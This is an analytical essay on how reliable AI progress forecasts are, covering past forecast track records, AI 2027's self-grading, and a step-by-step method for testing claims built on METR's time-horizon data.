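Even strong evidence that critics were excluded wouldn't show that they were right. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard correlation coefficient, used statistics to argue against Jewish immigration to Britain. His conclusions about immigrants were wrong, but the coefficient is sound, and researchers who find his politics repellent still use it. Similarly, a company may promote an AGI forecast to attract investors, and the forecast may still turn out to be correct.

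Excluding some experts' results affects how much a reader can learn from agreement among the rest. Suppose ten groups model the same danger, and five find a high risk and five a low one. If funders publicise only the alarming results, or companies only the reassuring ones, the public sees five reports that all agree. That agreement comes from the selection, and a reader who learns of the selection should stop treating the agreement as evidence. Each report's argument is still as good as it was before, so the reader should move back towards what they would have believed without the reports, but has no reason to go past that point to the opposite conclusion.

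## What the record of past forecasts shows

Anyone can already check what a forecaster said about 2025, but people disagree about how much that helps in judging the same forecaster's predictions for 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust a good record only for further predictions of the same kind, while the AI Futures Project uses the accuracy of *AI 2027*'s first-year predictions to adjust its dates for everything that follows. Who is right depends on whether forecasters who are accurate about near events and test scores are also accurate about distant events and catastrophes.

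### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

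The comparison between experts and others was a mistake, as both men now agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a spreadsheet. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on, say, a model or an argument, and the paper apparently treated this as a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

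| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it sooner than the other groups did, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". These people may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected AGI soon.

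The 15 failures are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Because human-level AI did not exist by 2012, a prediction could be resolved by then only by failing, once its date had passed. That excluded almost everyone who named a distant year, so the resolved predictions were bound to be short-range failures, however skilled the forecasters were.

Researchers' expected date for AI stayed about the same between older surveys and 2023. The older surveys, in a chart reproduced by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, clustered around 2040 to 2050, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047. The questions and respondents differed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the results don't fit the common belief that forecasters always put AI twenty years away, because the expected date would then move back by a year every year.

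Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement finds that people become accurate at tasks they repeat often, if they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that feedback when forecasting AGI. Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by breaking the question into parts or publishing interim predictions, but many in the database only reported a feeling.

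Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish problems that steady work can solve from problems that need insight. Managers can estimate roughly when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. An extrapolated trend can therefore predict when AGI will arrive only if steady work is enough to build it, and the trend doesn't show whether it is.

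### How accuracy falls with distance

Other fields have longer records. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock studied 284 political and economic experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

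Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes provide some of the best evidence that short-range success can justify long-range trust, but the evidence is limited to success on the same topic. Both topics also involve slow processes with many past cases, and the forecasts were scored against events that people could observe.

Technology forecasts do best when they extend a measured trend. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple extrapolation rules on the costs of 62 technologies, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. Errors grew as the rules predicted further ahead, but regularly enough for a forecaster to estimate them in advance. Lists of future inventions have a more mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had the list assessed in 2002, and the judges considered about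 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

METR's time horizon resembles the trends that Nagy and colleagues studied, although it covers far fewer years. The forecast that AI escapes human control is closer to an item on Kahn and Wiener's list, and no measured trend leads up to it.

### The tournament's first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probabilities that participants had given in 2022 to what AI then achieved:

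| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results favour the experts over the more cautious superforecasters, but they aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four. Four independent results would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The actual evidence is closer to that from a single question, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

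The experts may also have been right about AI because experts are generally hopeful about their own fields, not because they had special insight. On climate technology, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters, but both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

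Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

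The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk, and found correlations close to zero. This doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions, because the 38 questions barely separated good forecasters from poor ones (the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart), and many had nothing to do with AI. But the tournament's results are not enough to justify citing a good short-range record in support of an extinction estimate.

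### One year ahead

Forecasts over a single year have done better, at least on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
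| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The last two rows show errors in opposite directions. People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated AI revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that forecasters had less reliable data on these effects than on test scores.

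Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey gives almost no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s. Epoch AI mentions a disagreement that helps explain why. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-author of *GATE*, expects it to take decades. They disagree mainly about how benchmark scores relate to progress towards AGI, and less about how fast the scores will rise, so even perfect forecasts of the scores would not show which of them is right.

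The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among the experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

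The panel has already underestimated AI progress at least once. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, more than four years earlier than the median expert predicted.

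A reader pointed out beneath the post that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, a standard 95% interval for the system's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so the panel may have been less wrong about ability than the scores suggest. But the panel was asked to predict the best score any system would get, and its forecast of that was still wrong. A careful forecaster would have allowed for the chance of one system getting lucky on a 15-problem test.

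### AI 2027 against events

Detailed scenarios are unlikely to come true in full, but they are easier to grade than vague ones. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team accepted this trade-off to offer specific hypotheses. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's self-assessment from early 2026, estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario and puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

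OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as predicted. The biggest shortfall in coding was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

Other choices could have changed the overall grade. METR's 80% time horizon grew 4% faster than in a central run of the forecasting model that followed the scenario's timeline, but at only 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty curve on the scenario's website. The 65% grade is an average over categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team used categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is a sensible reason, and this choice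 lowered the grade.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September, and called this "remarkably close" to the 85% that it took the scenario to predict for August. (Epoch AI gives 80.9% as the best score of the whole year.) But AI gained 10 of the predicted 13 points in about six months instead of four, roughly half the predicted pace. Short-range forecasts like this nearly always look close because the starting score is already near the target.

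The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. It admitted that some were easy, such as training AI to follow a written specification, which companies already did when the scenario was published. One clear miss was giving a single American company a lead of three to nine months. The team now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

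In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping the slow SWE-bench result raises the estimate, while dropping computing power, which was mostly on schedule, probably lowers it. Someone would have to grade the same predictions twice to learn whether progress had sped up relative to the scenario.

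The update also lists new misses. The team saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026, and it called its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. Some grades hide a hit and a miss by averaging them. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a team member explained that an 80% grade for company finances averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was behind.

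The team uses these grades to revise its dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. This assumes that the later stages will be slow by the same factor, but they depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which 2025 was too early to test. The closest measure, how much AI was already helping with research, was behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

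### The moving dates

The team's own forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, both within about three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

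Most of the reasons were new measurements. METR had tested more systems, and the team's estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A good part of his shift therefore came from a new opinion about the required horizon, which nobody has measured.

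The mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again and added a forecast that people can check sooner. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The uplift should reach 3 after five months and 5 after ten. If it falls short, Kokotajlo's estimate of the growth rate was too high.

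The uplift from AI is hard to measure. One METR study found a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey. If the starting uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, an automated coder would take about 33 months to develop. If it were 4, that would fall to 13 months.

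The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes the forecasts more useful to a government considering a slowdown, but harder to score, because a forecast that turns out too early will not count as wrong if companies pause or a law slows development.

Forecasts from larger groups have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues report that expected dates on Metaculus's questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. In surveys of researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because several independent methods moved in the same direction. But these forecasters all saw the same products and read the same news, so their methods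 are less independent than they seem.

A 45-year shift mainly shows that the earlier forecasts were poor or that something very surprising happened. It doesn't show that the new forecasts are good. It also isn't a reason to expect another shift in the same direction, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should already have moved it.

### Sceptics on the same test

Predictions that AI would fall short of a goal by a given date have often failed quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on an exam of his, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on at least five of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got its first A that March. The superforecasters were sceptical too when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025, though nobody presented their forecast that way.

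Many sceptical claims come without a date, so nobody can score them. Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Systems have improved greatly since then, but the title doesn't specify how close the wall is or how anyone would recognise it. A prediction that AGI will arrive "soon" has the same problem.

Some forecasts of small effects are precise but hard to check. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07% a year, which ordinary swings in the statistics would hide. A productivity boom could prove him wrong before 2034. If there is no boom, the figures won't show whether his estimate was more accurate than one three times as high.

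Sceptics have a better record on the boldest claims. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to clarify what the prediction means and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true, while crediting the company for naming a date at all.

Another dispute, over when AI will match top human forecasters, is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover questions about January to May 2026, ten professional forecasters still beat the leading bots on the 99 questions both groups answered. This counts against the early end of Cowen's range but is little test of Silver's, because he didn't expect AI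 to catch up until well into the 2030s.

Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores and revenue. Those who expect rapid change have more often been wrong about how quickly governments and the public would react.

### Famous hits and famous misses

Most people hear about only a few forecasts, and these are rarely typical. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come. His record is still impressive, but readers learned about the post because its predictions had done well, and the less successful forecasts of 2021 weren't publicized in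 this way.

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person would seem to have great foresight to anyone who hadn't heard of the other 999. Kokotajlo wasn't guessing at random, and his predictions were far more specific, but nobody can tell how much of his success was skill without knowing how many similar attempts failed.

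Citing only the failed forecasts is just as misleading. When Donald Michie surveyed researchers in 1972, fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median estimate was 50 years away, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. But people often quote Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, recorded in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, to argue that AI researchers have always been wildly optimistic.

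A better way to grade a forecast is to score all of its main claims. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rates one, that freely downloadable AI systems would fall behind, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would change each verdict. An admirer could still report three successes out of four by leaving out the predictions that are open or too early to grade, while a critic could count them and report three out of eight. The predictions rated on track could also still prove wrong.

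Checking a model's inputs can be more informative than checking only the date it predicts. In the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's biological anchors model. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between algorithms becoming 3.7 times as efficient and 243 times as efficient. This input, which Cotra had said she was least sure of, was enough on its own to make the forecast date too late.

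### From test scores to loss of control

A forecast of catastrophe depends on several claims, and the record so far mainly tests whether current trends in AI ability will continue. If someone gives a 60% chance that they will, a 50% chance that AI will then automate AI research, and a 10% chance that people will lose control as a result, the chance of losing control in this way is 3%. If a run of accurate forecasts raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 4.5%, and even certainty about the trend would raise it only to 5%. Changing the last figure from 10% to 1% would cut the original total to 0.3%, and no forecast resolved so far provides evidence about which of those two figures is closer to the truth.

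The record so far provides a little evidence about the middle step. Measurements of coding uplift and of AI's share of research work can show whether automation is arriving on schedule. On loss of control, a commenter on the grading post observed that nobody can grade the claim that an AI system is safely aligned with its developers' intentions "until something goes properly wrong". Even then, a contained accident would be weak evidence about accidents that people couldn't contain.

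The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't. The institute will be able to use this and the other answers due that year to test whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight.

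## How to test a model-based claim

An official who has to advise a minister this year can test most parts of a forecast without waiting for the tournament's results in 2030. Seven steps are enough for a first assessment, and most need only a spreadsheet. One claim worth testing is that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, an extrapolation linked to the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

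### State the exact claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes three questions for policymakers: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. A high score is good evidence that an AI system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It is weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It is very little evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, although some developers have claimed that it shows this.

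As reported, the claim about research projects leaves open what share of projects AI must complete, who chooses the research question, and whether "could" means a 10% chance or a 60% chance. Here is a version that someone could score: by the end of June 2028, an AI system will complete half of a set of research tasks that each take a skilled person about 500 hours, or three months. This is an easier test for the AI than the original, because someone else chooses the questions and decides what counts as an answer.

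If nobody can restate a model-based claim so that it is clear what evidence would count against it, the claim deserves no more weight than its author's general opinion.

### Separate data from judgement

The analyst next lists everything the date depends on and marks where each item comes from. For the three-month claim, the list is short:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 500 hours | Arithmetic |
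| Current 50% time horizon | 16 hours in March 2026 | METR's tests, at the limit of what they can measure |
| Doubling time | 89, 131 or 196 days | METR's data, but choosing between them is a judgement |
| The trend continues for five more doublings | Assumed | Judgement |
| Test tasks resemble research projects | Assumed | Judgement |

The three doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

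Even the measured inputs contain some judgement. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that about one in five of its researchers' estimates differs from the true length by more than a factor of four.

The starting point is also uncertain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

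A calculation can be clear even when people disagree widely about its inputs. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. One of the estimators argued that estimates based on old accident records must allow for improvements in safety standards since then.

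Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about existential hazards. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without reference to particular data, models or arguments. That included every source on AI. They also rated the methods people use, and these are most of their ratings:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for a small team | Usefulness for policy |
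|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
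| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

(A fault tree is the kind of failure map that engineers draw for nuclear plants. A Bayesian network also allows for causes that affect each other.)

The ratings are informal, but the trade-off between rigour and accessibility is clear, which helps explain why weak methods are so common. The three-month claim is an extrapolation, so it starts near the bottom of the ratings. It probably deserves a higher rating than an extrapolation from small disasters to extinction, because METR has at least measured the quantity being extrapolated.

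Beard and colleagues thought structured discussion was especially promising for AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later tried something close to it, and the two sides still disagreed at the end. Estimates collected this way are still opinions rather than data, even if the procedure is better.

Multiplying experts' median estimates can give a different result from taking the median of their own conclusions. Suppose three experts put the chance that superintelligence will arrive at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. Multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%.

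Staff surveys also count as judgement, even when people report on their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is still a reason not to treat a survey answer as a measurement.

A model whose result depends mainly on judgement is a carefully stated opinion, and it should carry about as much weight as that opinion would without the model.

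### Vary the assumptions

If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every T days, it reaches 500 hours after

T × log₂(500/h) days

Going from 16 hours to 500 takes 4.97 doublings. METR's 80% horizon for the same system is about 3.1 hours, which is 7.33 doublings short of 500 hours. The table starts from mid-March 2026 and uses the same doubling times for both success rates because METR finds the two trends very similar.

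| Doubling time | 500 hours at 50% success | 500 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Mid-2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | End of 2027 | October 2028 |
| 196 days | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which also gives a date of October 2028. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the date by seven to fifteen months, depending on how fast the horizon is assumed to grow.

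Someone relying on the research might want an even higher success rate. A curve of the shape METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, gives a 95% horizon of about half an hour. Reaching 500 hours from there would take ten doublings, or until October 2029 at 131 days per doubling. This figure is much less reliable than the others because METR's curve fits badly at high success rates.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less than one might expect, because halving it adds only one doubling. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system at the time, in several ways:

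| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, extra successes lowered the 50% horizon in the second row. METR's curve assumes that AI almost never fails at very short tasks, so when a system does fail at a few, the fit flattens the whole curve. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve at long task lengths, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the short failures made the curve steeper again, which cut the 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubled the 80% horizon.

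A related mistake affected METR's published results until March 2026. The fitting procedure included a penalty that slightly flattened every curve, and removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days predate this correction, which would probably lengthen the shortest by only a few days.

Changing one input at a time can miss the combined effect. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 138 days. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon reaches 500 hours in January 2028. If the lowest estimate in the table is right, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon needs the same reduction, the starting point falls to about 7 hours. That alone would delay the date by five months. But the correction hardly changes the horizons of older systems, so it also lowers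 the estimate of past growth, to one doubling every 163 days. With both changes, the date moves to December 2028.

In 2010, the statistician Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against testing a model by changing one input at a time. If a model has ten inputs, their possible values form a ten-dimensional box. A test that starts in the middle and changes each input on its own stays within the largest ball that fits inside the box, which fills only 0.25% of it.

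Saltelli and colleagues proposed a wider check called sensitivity auditing in 2013. It covers the people who use the model as well as the equations. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks who chose the question, and checks whether anyone has understated the uncertainty. The auditor also checks for exaggerated uncertainty, which can help opponents of regulation. For the three-month claim, an auditor might ask why an advocate quoted the 89-day trend, or why a sceptic quoted the 196-day one.

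If reasonable changes to the model move the result past the date in the claim, the model supports a range of dates rather than that one date. The mid-2028 claim fails this test because three of the six dates in the table for 50% and 80% success are earlier and three are later.

### Run the model on past data

Anyone can test a model by fitting it only to earlier data and checking whether it predicts the recent past. Kwa and colleagues published their seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that pace, the horizon should have reached about 3.6 hours by March 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours, and even the bottom of the interval was more than twice the forecast. Their main estimate was much too slow, though Kwa and colleagues had mentioned that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

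A METR employee describes a similar surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When the author made forecasts for 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the author thought the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

The 89-day trend does far better on the same test. Starting from one hour in early 2025, it gives about 20 hours by March 2026. But METR calculated the 89-day figure in January 2026, using data from most of that period, so the match is not a successful prediction.

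The past data can change as well. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some of that drop came from testing fewer systems, but METR attributes it mainly to the revised estimates. METR thinks the new tasks are better and probably measure a slightly different mix of difficulty. The same forecast might therefore score well against the old series and badly against the new one.

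A model that fails this step has the wrong pace or the wrong shape, and its forecast needs different dates or wider date ranges. The seven-month trend failed because it was too slow, so its failure is no reason to dismiss the three-month claim as alarmist.

Assuming that the fastest recent pace will last would also be a mistake. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been devoting a rapidly rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and that this share can't keep growing so fast once it is large. If the doubling time changed from 89 days to 196 at the start of 2027, the horizon would reach 500 hours in November 2027, about six months later than without the slowdown. The delay is short because three of the five doublings needed would have happened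 before the slowdown.

### Compare a simpler rival

METR's data include an example of a simple model outperforming a more flexible one. METR's standard curves have a different slope for each AI system, while an alternative uses the same slope for all of them. METR tested both by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curves and predicting the missing results. The common slope gave better predictions. It also lowered the estimated horizon of the leading system, Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to a little over 8.

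The same question applies to the trend over time. METR compared exponential growth with a straight line and with a hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, as does the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 timelines forecast. For systems released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either alternative. That comparison is now old and covers horizons of only about an hour, so it doesn't rule out acceleration since then. Still, someone who predicts acceleration should show what the exponential gets wrong.

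Comparing a model with a rival can also show where its answer comes from. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck criticised the models economists use to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimates ran from about $11 to more than $200, and much of the gap came from the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $52,000 today at a rate of 3%, and $249,000 at 1.4%. Pindyck also thought the models gave an illusion of knowledge. He complained that their equations linking temperature to economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that policymakers could learn nothing from the models about catastrophic warming, which he thought mattered most.

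His criticism suggests a quick test. If one line of arithmetic and one disputed assumption reproduce a model's main result, the other equations add little support, and critics should concentrate on the assumption. The three-month date is already one line of arithmetic, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a more elaborate model. A larger model that gives the same date is stronger evidence only if there is separate evidence for its other parts.

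Pindyck recommended relying on expert opinion about catastrophic outcomes instead, and later surveyed experts himself. This makes the judgement easier to see, but it has the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Dropping the model also doesn't remove the need to choose a discount rate.

### Check who has reproduced it

Rerunning an author's code can catch arithmetic mistakes. Analysing the same data differently shows how much the result depends on the method. Only new measurements can show whether the original ones were flawed.

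METR publishes its code and data, which makes the first two kinds of check possible. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, refitted the data and found the same exponential growth. But some apparent confirmations only repeat the original data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR, so citing both charts means citing the same measurements twice.

New measurements are harder to get. METR retested five AI systems on the old tasks after switching to different testing software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the published intervals. The retest is a useful check, although the same organisation ran it on the same tasks.

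Outsiders can't repeat the whole test, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. If it published them, companies could train their systems on the answers, and the test would lose much of its value. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies can already influence the results. The leading systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours. Only 14 tasks fall in that range, and their topics are public. A company could raise its score by training on the same topics, perhaps without intending to. A reply to the post points out that the trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data.

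Claude Opus 4.6 made the worry more concrete, because its horizon was 40% shorter when measured on private tasks alone. METR traced this mainly to five public tasks in AI research. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That is plausible, but readers have to take Anthropic's answer on trust.

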